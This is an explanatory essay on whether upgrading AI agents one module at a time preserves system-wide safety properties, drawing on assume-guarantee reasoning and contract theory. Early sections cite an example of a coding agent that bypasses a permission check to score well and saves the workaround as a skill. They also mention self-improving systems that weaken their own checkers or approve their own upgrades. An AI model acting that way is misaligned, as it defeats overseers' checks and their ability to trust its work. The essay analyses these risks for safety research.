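# Whether module-by-module self-improvement can preserve system-wide safety properties

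## What it means to upgrade a system one module at a time

In module-by-module self-improvement, people or other AI systems replace one part of an AI system at a time. The part may be a language model, the memory it draws on, a tool it can call, or the workflow that determines which step comes next. Developers can check each new part before installing it. The question is when checks on individual parts are enough to preserve a property of the whole system, such as a spending limit. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1970s, as they learned to divide large programs among many programmers. AI developers face it now because they have begun to update the parts of their systems separately, and because AI often writes the updates.

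### Agents as collections of replaceable parts

An agent, in this field, is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or records of past runs update something that it keeps and reuses, so that its later behaviour changes. Their survey, which appeared in October 2026, describes the agent at step t as four components:

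A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. M is memory and context, such as stored preferences, notes on earlier tasks and retrieved documents. T covers tools and skills, where a skill is a reusable procedure for some kind of task. W is the workflow, including how work is routed between agents. Other researchers use nearly the same categories. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tool and workflow evolution, and *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) cites an earlier survey that lists parameters, context, toolset and architecture.

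The software around a model, called the harness, manages memory, runs tools and determines when the work is finished. Outsiders can often edit the harness but not the model, because, as *GUARD* (2026) notes, the strongest models tend to sit behind closed interfaces with their parameters fixed. Much current work on self-improvement therefore leaves the model unchanged. For example, *SkillSmith* (2026) describes a system with a fixed model, separate libraries of individually versioned skills and tools, and a graph of the dependencies among them.

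Language models already do much of the editing. In the experiments in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a proposer model wrote five candidate changes to the harness in each of ten rounds. A selector, also a language model, then weighed the candidates' performance, complexity and risk of regression. The model that carried out the tasks stayed fixed during a run, but it too changes when its developer releases a new version. Yu and colleagues imitated such upgrades by moving a harness through four successive Gemini models and revising it further under each. The harness and the model can thus change on separate schedules, without a redesign of the whole system.

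Self-improving systems vary widely in how they test a proposed change before adopting it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a gate that accepts a new harness only if the altered code runs and the system does no worse than before on a reserved set of tasks. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, classified existing methods and found a wider range. Some check only that the changed part compiles or is compatible with the parts around it. Others require a better result on a single task or a whole benchmark, and a few, such as the memory system A-MEM, keep new material without any separate test.

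Most of these gates measure performance, but Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that a performance gain does not by itself show that an update preserved safety. Their example is a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score, and stores the workaround as a skill for later tasks. A gate based only on scores would accept that skill.

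### A purchasing assistant and some definitions

For example, an owner might give a purchasing assistant a shopping list and a rule that it must never spend more than 100. The assistant's parts include a planner that chooses what to buy and an estimator that predicts what each item will cost.

A module is a part of a system that developers can replace without rebuilding the rest. The classic source is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which treats a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a stretch of code. Dividing a program into pieces does not by itself make the pieces replaceable. Parnas's example is a small program that rotates each line of a text so that every word comes first in turn, then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In one design, each module performed one stage of this processing and all of them relied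 on the same storage format, so changing the format meant changing every module. In another, a single module held the format and hid it from the others, so only that module had to change.

An interface is the set of channels through which modules are designed to affect one another. The interface between the planner and the estimator is narrow. The planner sends the name of an item, and the estimator returns an estimated price.

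A trace is a complete record of what a system or module does, step by step. For example, in a short trace, the assistant might ask for the price of paper, receive an estimate of 20, place the order and pay 21. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), whose definitions are still standard, models a trace as an infinite sequence of states. If a run stops, its last state is repeated forever. The paper defines a property as a set of traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

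A formal safety property says that something bad never happens. More exactly, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring the trace back into P. "The assistant never pays out more than 100 in total" is an example. If the total reaches 101, there is a particular payment at which the rule broke, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. (Even a refund is no help, since the rule counts money paid out.)

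A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for example that every item on the list eventually gets either a purchase or a refusal. Formally, every finite opening stretch of a run must have some continuation that satisfies the property. However long an item has waited, it may still get an answer, so no finite test can catch a violation. An owner who wants a test to be able to catch violations has to add a deadline, which turns the rule into a safety property such as "every item gets an answer within ten minutes."

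Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove the safety part, one looks for a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the total so far is at most 100". To prove the liveness part, one looks for a quantity that shrinks during the run and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of unanswered items.

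The formal meaning of "safety" has little to do with the everyday one. Alpern and Schneider require only that the bad thing happen at an identifiable point, and their examples include first-come-first-served, a rule about queues. "The assistant never buys blue pens" would also qualify. An assistant that spends 99 on something dangerous still keeps within its spending limit, as does one that is switched off. In the ordinary sense, a safe system is unlikely to do serious harm, and an aligned system pursues what its designers or users actually want. Approximating either claim may take many formal properties, and perhaps no list of them would be complete.

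### How the assistant keeps to its limit

The limit of 100 is a system-wide property, a statement about the whole assistant's behaviour that upgrades are meant to preserve. No single module can ensure it, because the planner has no information about what the shops will charge and the estimator has none about how much the planner will buy. Each module can help maintain the limit if it has a contract, which states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds.

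The planner guarantees that the estimated prices of everything it buys add up to at most 95. The estimator guarantees that the real price of an item is at most 1.05 times its estimate, on the assumption that the planner buys the same item it asked about. Write e₁, e₂ and so on for the estimates and r₁, r₂ and so on for the prices actually paid. Then

r₁ + r₂ + … ≤ 1.05 × (e₁ + e₂ + …) ≤ 1.05 × 95 = 99.75

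Suppose the planner chooses three items with estimates of 40, 30 and 25, which uses up its whole allowance of 95. If the estimator meets its contract, the shops can charge at most 42, 31.50 and 26.25. That comes to 99.75, which leaves at least 0.25 of the 100-unit budget unspent.

The calculation doesn't depend on how either module works. The estimator might be a table of last month's prices or a neural network trained on millions of receipts, and the planner might be forty lines of code or the newest language model. Whatever is inside the modules, the total stays under 100 as long as the two guarantees hold, so it is plausible that developers could keep replacing the modules indefinitely.

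### The upgrade argument

An upgrade replaces one module with a new version that is meant to be better at that module's task. The checker is whatever decides whether an upgrade is acceptable. It may be a program that verifies proofs, a suite of tests, a language model acting as judge, or a person. The reasoning about the assistant generalises to an argument with six premises, which are listed below, followed by what would make each one false.

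1. Every module has a contract, and the modules in place at the start meet theirs. This is false if some module, a general-purpose language model perhaps, does work for which nobody can write down a guarantee.

2. The contracts together imply the system-wide property. A gap in the arithmetic is enough to defeat this: had the planner's allowance been 96, the estimator's margin would have permitted spending of 100.80.

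3. The checker shows that every new version meets its module's contract. It has not done so if a new estimator passes a thousand test purchases and then puts the next item at half its real price.

4. Modules affect one another only in ways the contracts describe. A price file that the planner can overwrite and the estimator reads, and that no contract mentions, would falsify this.

5. The system-wide property is the one people want, a claim known as adequacy. It is false if the owner also cares what the money buys.

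6. The checker and the contracts stay trustworthy as the system changes. This premise goes if an upgrade can loosen a contract or weaken the checker, or if a system comes to approve its own upgrades on grounds that nobody else can verify.

The conclusion is that any sequence of upgrades preserves the system-wide property. The derivation is a simple induction. At the start every module meets its contract, so the property holds. One upgrade puts in a new module that meets the same contract as the old one and leaves the others as they were, so every contract still holds, and the property with them. The same step applies to the next upgrade and to the thousandth, in whatever order they come. (Two modules may each rely on the other's guarantee, and formal rules of composition settle when such mutual reliance is legitimate.)

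Adequacy plays no part in this induction. Without it the upgrades would still preserve the property faithfully, but it would be the wrong property.

If the premises are true, a developer needs far fewer checks. A system with four modules, each of which goes through ten versions, has 10,000 possible combinations. Instead of testing them all, the developer can check each version on its own, 40 in all, and prove once that the contracts imply the property. A developer who changes a module every day could not test every combination but might well manage the separate checks.

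In *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, Parnas proposed proving a large program correct one module at a time. For each module, one lists the properties it should guarantee and the properties it expects of the others, then proves the guarantees using the expectations as axioms. One then uses the theorems about the separate modules to prove the whole program correct. The same lists determine which changes are permissible, because a programmer may change one module alone only if the assumptions other modules make about it remain true. Parnas defined the connections between modules as these assumptions, and called it "a highly dangerous oversimplification" to equate the connections with the parameters and shared data that diagrams usually show.

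In 1971, a class of undergraduates tested the method on a small scale. Fifteen students, working independently, each wrote a module of the text-rotation program that met its specification. Five others were excluded from the count because their modules did not. The fifteen modules could be combined into 192 different versions of the program. To save money, the testers tried only 25 versions, and all 25 ran. The modules were short and precisely specified, and Parnas did not regard the result as proof that the method would work on larger systems.

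Developers of self-improving agents have so far adopted the modular procedure without the full argument behind it. Shah and Kathrotia describe ModularRSI, which divides a harness into five modules, validates changes to each separately, then merges the accepted changes and resolves conflicts between them. If all six premises were true of such a system, none of those conflicts would affect the protected property.

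Two recent surveys are relevant to the premises about people's wishes and the checker. Chen and colleagues note that an update that passes the current checks complies with the controls then in force, which may omit some of what users or the system require. Gong and colleagues add that the programs that propose and judge updates can also change during self-improvement, and they treat these changes as part of the system's evolution, to be tracked with the rest.

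## Assume-guarantee reasoning and how local proofs combine

The upgrade argument requires the modules' contracts to imply the system-wide property. For the purchasing assistant, one line of arithmetic established this, but larger systems need general rules for combining proofs about separate modules into a proof about the whole. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and laid most of its foundations in the early 1980s. Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) dealt with programs that communicate only by messages. Jones, in *Specification and Design of (Parallel) Programs* (1983), gave each program two conditions, one describing the interference it must tolerate from other programs and one limiting the interference it may cause. In 1984, Pnueli extended the approach to temporal logic, which expresses statements about "always" and "eventually". Abadi and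 Lamport gave a more general account in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995).

### The basic rule

Suppose that a system consists of two modules, M₁ and M₂, and write M₁ ∥ M₂ for the two running together. When one module sends a message and the other receives it, both take that step at once. Otherwise each proceeds at its own pace. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, use the standard notation for a statement about a single module:

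⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

This triple means that every system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P, whatever else the system contains. For a module that needs no assumption, A is simply "true". The basic rule for two modules is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

In the purchasing assistant, M₁ could be the planner, M₂ the estimator, P the spending limit of 100, and A the estimator's 5 percent margin. A planner that keeps to its contract and buys only items it has asked about satisfies P under A. If the estimator satisfies A, it follows from the rule that the two together stay within the spending limit.

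A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its conditions are. This rule is sound because its conditions imply that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P. M₂ satisfies A in any surroundings, so M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies A. By the definition of the triple, every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, so M₁ ∥ M₂ does too.

The definition covers every possible system containing M, which is too many to check one by one. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) proves that a single search is enough for formal safety properties and modules with finitely many states. One writes P as a small machine that follows the system's actions and enters an error state as soon as they break the property. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, then runs this machine alongside M and A and looks for a path to the error state. If it finds one, surroundings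 that perform exactly the actions on that path will satisfy A and still break P, so the triple is false. If it finds none, the triple is true, because no surroundings that satisfy A can lead M to violate P.

A rule is complete if it can prove every true conclusion of its kind, given a suitable assumption. The basic rule is trivially complete. If M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, we can take A to be a full description of M₂, which M₂ satisfies. Checking that M₁ satisfies P when it runs together with A is then the same as the original problem, because A is equivalent to M₂.

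The size of A therefore matters in practice. Two modules with 1,000 states each can have a million states in combination, and four can have a trillion. In general, n modules with m states each can have mⁿ, as Nejati, Abd. Ghani and colleagues (2017) note in *Handling State Space Explosion in Component-Based Systems*. Decomposition helps only if A is much smaller than M₂ and still restricts M₂'s behaviour enough for M₁ to satisfy P. Taking A to be "true" makes it as small as possible, but then the planner would have to stay under 100 whatever the real prices were. Taking A to be M₂ saves no work and would also rule out most upgrades, because a new estimator could return only figures that the old one could have returned.

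The most lenient assumption for a given M₁ and P, called the weakest assumption, admits exactly those surroundings in which M₁ satisfies P. It exists for every finite-state module, and an algorithm can construct it. The assistant's 5 percent margin is stricter. Suppose the planner buys three items estimated at 40, 30 and 25, and the shops charge 50, 25 and 20. The first price exceeds the permitted 42, so the estimator has broken its contract, yet the total is only 95. The weakest assumption would allow these prices. But it depends on everything the planner might buy, so replacing the planner could change it. A checker can apply the 5 percent margin to one item at a time, whichever planner is in use.

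### When each module relies on the other

The basic rule needs a module whose guarantee holds without any assumption, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose the assistant pays from an account containing 100, and shops add a surcharge for customers whose accounts are overdrawn. The estimator can then guarantee its margin only while the account is in credit, and the planner can keep the account in credit only while the margin holds.

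The assistant is safe because of the order of events. The account is in credit at the time of the first estimate, so that estimate is within its margin. The first purchase therefore leaves the account in credit, so the second estimate is within its margin too, and so on. The two conditional statements alone do not establish that both guarantees hold, because "X if Y" and "Y if X" are both true when X and Y are both false.

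The general proof is an induction over time. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two modules' guarantees, both of them formal safety properties, and let G₁(n) mean that nothing in the first n steps has broken G₁. The circular rule requires, for every n from 0 upwards:

M₁ ensures that if G₂(n), then G₁(n + 1)

M₂ ensures that if G₁(n), then G₂(n + 1)

After zero steps nothing has happened, so G₁(0) and G₂(0) are true. If G₁(n) and G₂(n) are true, the two requirements imply G₁(n + 1) and G₂(n + 1). By induction, both guarantees hold after any finite number of steps. Since a violation of a formal safety property always shows after finitely many steps, both guarantees hold for the entire run, and so does any system-wide property that they jointly imply.

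The circular argument needs a delay on only one side. In the assistant, each purchase depends on an estimate made just before it, but each estimate depends only on earlier purchases. One can therefore prove the guarantee for each estimate first, then the guarantee for the purchase that follows it.

The induction fails for liveness properties. If two modules each guarantee "if you eventually send, I eventually send", both can satisfy that statement by silently waiting forever for the other's message. An assistant could get stuck this way if its planner named an item only after seeing a price list, while its estimator compiled price lists only for items the planner had named. It would never exceed its budget, but it would never buy anything either. The induction doesn't rule this out because no finite stretch of silence violates the guarantee "I eventually send". G₁(n) and G₂(n) are therefore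 true for every n, even though both guarantees are false.

The problem becomes clear if each module guarantees to send a message by a deadline of step 10. After nine steps with no messages, neither module has missed its deadline, so the circular rule requires each to send at step 10 even though it has received nothing. A module that only waits for the other fails this requirement, and a checker examining it alone would reject it.

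Circular reasoning can also fail for formal safety properties if the delay is missing. Suppose that M₁ outputs a number x and M₂ outputs a number y, and that at every step M₁ copies y while M₂ copies x. M₁ guarantees that x is always 0 if y is always 0, and M₂ guarantees the converse. But both modules also follow their instructions if x and y are 1 at every step. Suppose instead that M₁ outputs 0 at the first step and afterwards copies the value y had one step earlier, and that M₂ does the same with x. The first outputs are 0, so the second are 0, and by induction all later outputs are 0. The initial 0 is needed as well as the delay, because two delayed copiers that both started at 1 would output 1 forever.

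Researchers have built this delay into the meaning of specifications. In Misra and Chandy's method, a process must meet its guarantee after each message if its assumption held up to the previous message. Abadi and Lamport required a module's guarantee to last at least one step longer than its assumption. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, a Caltech thesis, examines several symmetric ways to set up the circular argument. Only one avoids circular dependence. It requires specifications with the one-step delay and modules that are Moore components, whose output at each step depends on their stored state and not on that step's input.

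Modules that take turns exchanging messages usually already have the delay that the circular rule requires, since a reply can depend only on messages that have arrived. This makes the rule a plausible fit for language-model agents, at least for formal safety properties. The rule doesn't extend to secrecy, because checking secrecy requires comparing different runs.

### Learning assumptions from counterexamples

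For many years people had to write the assumptions by hand, which was difficult and limited the method's use. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had hoped that assume-guarantee reasoning would make large verification problems manageable, but they found in *You assume, we guarantee* that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstract modules, which are simplified stand-ins for the real ones.

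Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a way to automate this step for finite-state modules. It uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton, which is a simple machine that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others. L* uses membership queries to check whether a particular sequence belongs to the target set of sequences, and equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly that set. When a proposed automaton is wrong, the response includes a counterexample, which L* uses to build a better one.

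Here the goal is to learn the weakest assumption for M₁, and model checkers answer the queries. To answer a membership query, a checker simulates M₁ with the queried sequence of outside actions and determines whether P can fail. Model checkers then run up to two checks on each proposed assumption A.

The model checker first tests ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. If this fails, A is too lenient, and the counterexample identifies a sequence that A should exclude. If the triple holds, the checker tests ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩. If this fails, M₂ can perform some sequence that A excludes, but the fault may lie with either A or M₂. To find out which, the checker simulates M₁ with that sequence. If P holds, A was too strict and L* revises it. If P fails, the system has a real fault, and the sequence shows how to reproduce it.

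Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a simple communication channel. A module called Input accepts an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. A module called Output receives the item, produces it as output and acknowledges. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, beginning with an input. In simplified form, a search for the assumption that Input needs might go like this:

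1. Allow Output to do anything. The first check fails, because an output could occur before any input.

2. Forbid outputs altogether. The check fails again, because Output could acknowledge an item without producing it, and Input would then accept a second item.

3. Forbid outputs, and also forbid acknowledgements once an item has arrived. Input is now safe, since it simply gets stuck. But the real Output does produce an output after receiving an item, and a simulation shows that this is harmless, so the assumption is too strict.

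4. Require exactly one output between each sending and its acknowledgement, and none at any other time. Both checks succeed.

The assumption is no simpler than Output in an example this small, but the same assumption would still suffice if Output compressed, stored and translated each item before producing it.

The procedure always terminates for finite-state modules. In the worst case, L* reaches the weakest assumption, for which the two checks succeed exactly when the whole system satisfies P. It often stops sooner, with a smaller assumption. Circular rules are harder to automate. Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues worked on automating them in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, when automation was still largely limited to non-circular rules.

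Real programs have variables that can take a huge or unlimited range of values, which L* cannot handle directly. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to simple programs with such variables and repairs M₂ when the property fails. In the paper's example, M₂ reads a password of at least four digits and passes it to M₁, which encrypts it by doubling the number. The property forbids overflow, meaning numbers too large for the machine to store. A password of 2⁶³ becomes 2⁶⁴, which violates the property. The tool adds a condition to M₂ that passwords be less than 2⁶³, then proves that the repaired system is correct. In most of the paper's tests on communication protocols, the tool found a repair within two to five rounds, and its assumptions were significantly smaller than M₂.

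### How much work decomposition saves

Automatic learning also let researchers measure the benefits of decomposition without inventing an assumption for every case. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) did this in *Breaking up is hard to do*, using two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA. Cobleigh had helped develop the learning method, so the study was not hostile to it. For each system and property, they considered every way of dividing the system into two parts. They then increased the number of repeated tasks in the systems to see whether assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger versions than checking the whole system at once could.

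It could do so in only a few cases, and even in those the largest system it could handle was only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues described the results as discouraging. Since they had considered every two-way division, they are unlikely to have missed the good ones.

Assume-guarantee reasoning does better on systems with narrow interfaces. Păsăreanu and colleagues report a case study in which it outperformed a whole-system check by orders of magnitude, after someone noticed that the assumption needed to mention only some of the actions on the interface. They then automated the choice of actions with a tool that starts with a few and adds others when a counterexample shows that they matter. The gain thus depended on how little of one module's behaviour mattered to the other, which varies by system and property.

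More recent work looks for inductive invariants, the step-by-step conditions used to prove safety properties, instead of learning automata. Finding one for a large system is hard because every step of every module must preserve it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) give each module a contract and look for a local invariant that only that module's steps need to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an inductive invariant for the entire system.

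Their running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol for database transactions that involve several machines. Each machine reports to a manager when it is prepared to commit. If all of them are prepared, the manager tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. A machine may also abort on its own before it has reported. The property is that no machine commits while another aborts.

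This property is not inductive by itself. Suppose one machine has aborted but the manager's records list every machine as prepared. No machine has committed yet, so the property holds, but the manager's next message can make it false. The system never reaches such a state, but a global invariant still has to exclude it by relating the manager's records to the machines' states. Decomposition is simpler because the machines need to assume only that commit messages come after every machine has reported, and that the manager never sends both kinds of message. Under that assumption, no machine can commit while another aborts. The manager can satisfy the assumption by following its own rules, so this is an instance of the basic rule.

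Dardik and Kang also applied their method to an industrial protocol at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic technique could find an inductive invariant for it, but decomposition let them find one semi-automatically and complete a proof. Two case studies can't overturn Cobleigh and colleagues' broader result, though the MongoDB protocol is a much more demanding example than a textbook one.

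Cobleigh and colleagues measured the benefit of decomposition for verifying a given system. Frenkel and colleagues point out that the assumption A remains useful after the first proof, when a developer upgrades the system. If every behaviour of a new M₂ falls within A, the new system satisfies P, and nobody has to analyse M₁ again. Even if finding A takes as long as checking the whole system, reusing it might save time after a few versions of M₂.

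### Guarantees that hold only with some probability

Everything so far has concerned guarantees that hold on every run. A learned price estimator seldom has one, and its developers may be able to say only that it meets its margin with a certain probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed assume-guarantee rules for probabilistic automata, models in which some steps are random and others are open choices. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, extended the rules to probabilities that are not known exactly. They give this example of a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

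- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

Applying the rule twice gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the message arrives. The receiver's 0.7 is already the overall probability of success and accounts for failures in the other modules, so it should not be multiplied by 0.9 and 0.8. The assumption is now a statement about probabilities over all the system's runs, so no single trace can satisfy or break it. Thresholds also make the contracts brittle. If an upgraded channel broadcasts with probability 0.79, the receiver's contract no longer guarantees anything, although the message might still arrive almost as often as before.

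A different weakness of single-step guarantees is that the chances of failure add up. If the estimator misses its 5 percent margin on each item with probability at most 0.01, the probability of at least one miss is at most 0.03 over three purchases and at most 0.5 over fifty, whether or not the errors are independent. (If they are, the figure for fifty is about 0.4.) The induction over time still works, but its conclusion becomes less certain with every step. Upgrades also reduce certainty if the checker is fallible. If each check has a probability of at most 0.01 of letting a faulty version through, then over 40 checks (ten versions of each of four modules), the probability of accepting at least one faulty version is at most 0.4.

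The probabilities must also hold whatever choices the rest of the system makes. A 1 percent error rate on a typical shopping list doesn't guarantee this. A planner might get price estimates for 20 equivalent items and buy whichever looks cheapest. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 estimates misses its margin is about 0.18. Since a serious underestimate makes an item look cheap, the planner would buy badly estimated items far more than 1 percent of the time.

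The formal theory handles this with strategies, which choose each open action based on what has happened so far. A strategy for the combined system can use information about both modules, so it must be translated into a strategy for one module alone before that module's own guarantee can be applied. Mertens and colleagues do this with conditional probabilities, in effect averaging over what the other module may have done. A guarantee that covers all of a module's strategies then covers its behaviour inside the system.

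Their 2025 rules, some of which are circular, allow probabilities to depend on unknown parameters. For example, a parameter p might represent network congestion and affect the sender, the channel and the receiver together. The proof then has to work for every value of p within a stated range. If one can show for each module that increasing a parameter moves the relevant probability or expected reward in a single direction, another of their rules can establish the same for the combined system. A developer could learn from such a proof that a more reliable part makes the whole system more reliable, which a contract with a fixed threshold does not show.

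A parameter has one value throughout a run, so an error rate that drifts as circumstances change needs a different model. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives each random step a set of possible probability distributions, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks one each time. The assume-guarantee rules still hold if nature's choice can depend on the history of the run and the sets are convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members.

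They do not carry over straightforwardly when the sets are not convex, or when nature must fix its choice for each state once and for all. They can also fail with a common shortcut that combines modules by doing arithmetic on the ends of probability intervals. Convexity probably matters because viewing one module alone averages over the other module's behaviour. Suppose an estimator's error rate is either 1 percent or 5 percent, depending on the planner's state. If each planner state is equally likely, the estimator by itself appears to have an error rate of 3 percent. That rate is not in its model, so a proof that considered only the original two may not cover it.

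Completeness is also harder to achieve with probabilities. In the basic rule, A can always be M₂ itself, but not if assumptions must be formulas such as "the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8". Mertens and colleagues therefore provide a second set of rules for models with parameters, in which the assumptions are probabilistic automata. Those rules are complete, but one still has to find an automaton much smaller than the module it stands for.

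## Contracts and the conditions for replacing a module

Assume-guarantee rules help to prove that a given system is correct, but developers who plan to keep changing the system also need to know when a new version of a module can replace an old one. The theory of contracts addresses this question, and its central result states the upgrade argument as a theorem. Researchers developed much of the theory for car and aircraft makers, who assemble parts from many suppliers and want to know in advance that the parts will work together.

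### What a contract requires

A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces. A contains the traces in which the module's surroundings behave as the module assumes, and G contains those in which the module delivers what it guarantees. A module M is also a set of traces, namely all those it permits. It meets the contract if each of its traces lies in G or outside A. Writing ¬A for the traces outside A, the condition is:

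M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) instead defines M as meeting the contract if it satisfies G alongside any surroundings that satisfy A. The two definitions agree, because the most permissive surroundings that satisfy A allow every trace in A, and running M alongside them leaves exactly the traces of M that lie in A.

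Each trace records what happens in the whole system, and a module doesn't constrain the parts that don't concern it. When two modules run together, only the traces that both permit remain, so M₁ ∥ M₂ is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

In the purchasing assistant, the estimator's assumption A is "the planner buys only items it has asked about", and its guarantee G is "no price exceeds its estimate by more than 5 percent". If the planner asks about a stapler and then buys a desk, the trace lies outside A, so the estimator has met its contract whatever the desk costs.

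A contract requires nothing outside A, so adding all the traces in ¬A to G doesn't change which modules meet it. The formulas below assume that G already includes these traces, so M meets its contract if M ⊆ G.

### When one contract can stand in for another

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any module M that meets (A′, G′) also meets (A, G), since M ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, and it works in every environment that (A, G) allows.

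An estimator contract with a 2 percent margin refines the one with a 5 percent margin. So does a contract that keeps the 5 percent margin even when the planner buys a different colour of the item in its query. A contract that guarantees 2 percent only for stationery is not a refinement, because it adds an assumption about what the planner will buy. A specialised model may therefore be an unacceptable replacement even if it is much better at most of its work.

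*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) applies a similar idea to object-oriented programs, in which code written for one type of object may receive an object of another. It requires that any property provable about objects of a type also be true of objects of its subtypes. Matching the names and formats of operations is not enough, because a stack and a queue may both have operations called "put" and "get", but a stack returns the newest item and a queue the oldest. A stack can replace a "bag", whose "get" may return any item, because returning the newest is one of the choices a bag allows.

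Adding operations to a module can also cause problems. For example, a stack might have an extra operation that replaces its top item. A program that treats the stack as a bag will never use this operation, but in a shared database another program might use it on the same stack. Liskov and Wing therefore require extra operations to preserve what users of the original type can rely on over time, such as a bag's maximum size never changing. An estimator that gains a feature for editing stored prices raises the same problem, even if the planner never uses it.

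Their subtyping theory covers formal safety properties of single objects, but not liveness or properties that relate several objects. The spending limit relates the planner's choices to the estimator's errors, so subtyping alone cannot establish it.

De Alfaro and Henzinger's interface automata, introduced in 2001, deal with the order of messages. An interface automaton is a machine that, in each state, accepts certain messages and may send certain others. It expresses both an assumption, that no other messages will arrive, and a guarantee, that it will send no others. *An Interface Theory for Input/Output Automata* (2006) separated the two. A new version refines an old one if, at each point in an exchange, it accepts every message the old one would accept and sends only messages the old one might send. A new estimator could therefore accept a second question before answering the first, but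 it couldn't start sending unrequested price updates, because the planner might be unable to receive them.

Benveniste and several groups of colleagues developed a theory that covers these variants. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) presented an early version, in which refinement was called "dominance". *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) presents the mature version at book length. There, a contract consists of a set of correct modules and a set of legal surroundings, both of which can be described in any way. One contract refines another if it adds no correct modules and removes no legal surroundings. Pairs of assumptions and guarantees are one special case of this theory, and interface theories are another (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014, *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*).

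### Combining contracts and finding a missing one

If two modules with contracts C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) run together, the pair delivers both guarantees. What the pair needs from outside is less obvious, because each module may supply part of what the other assumes. The composition C₁ ∥ C₂ has:

guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂

assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The assumption amounts to "if both modules keep their guarantees, then both of their assumptions are true".

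This calculation can reveal a missing guarantee. Suppose the planner guarantees only that its estimates total at most 95. The combined contract then assumes that the planner buys only what it has asked about, which nobody outside the assistant can ensure. That condition belongs in the planner's guarantee. Adding it there makes the combined assumption true of every trace, so the assistant keeps to its limit without needing anything from outside.

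The quotient works in the other direction, starting from a contract C = (A, G) for the whole system and a contract C₁ = (A₁, G₁) for the existing part. The quotient C/C₁ is the most lenient contract for the missing module. The module may assume whatever the whole system assumes and whatever C₁ guarantees (A ∩ G₁). It must then guarantee whatever the whole system guarantees and whatever C₁ assumes (G ∩ A₁). Benveniste and colleagues describe the quotient as the minimal patch that makes an existing design meet a new specification.

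If the estimator is the missing module, its contract may assume that the planner buys only items it has asked about and that their estimates total at most 95. The contract must then guarantee that the prices total at most 100. If the same percentage margin applies to every item, prices can exceed estimates by up to 100/95 − 1, or about 5.26 percent, so the 5 percent contract is slightly stricter than necessary. The quotient resembles the weakest assumption that learning algorithms try to compute, but it depends on the planner's contract instead of the planner itself. Replacing the planner with another that meets the same contract therefore doesn't change the quotient.

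### The replacement theorem

Let a system have modules M₁, …, Mₙ with contracts C₁, …, Cₙ, and let P be a system-wide property. Suppose that:

1. Each module in place at the start meets its contract.

2. The guarantees together imply the property: G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ P.

3. Each upgrade replaces one module with a version that meets the same contract.

4. The traces of the whole system are those that all its modules permit.

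Then the system satisfies P after any number of upgrades, in any order.

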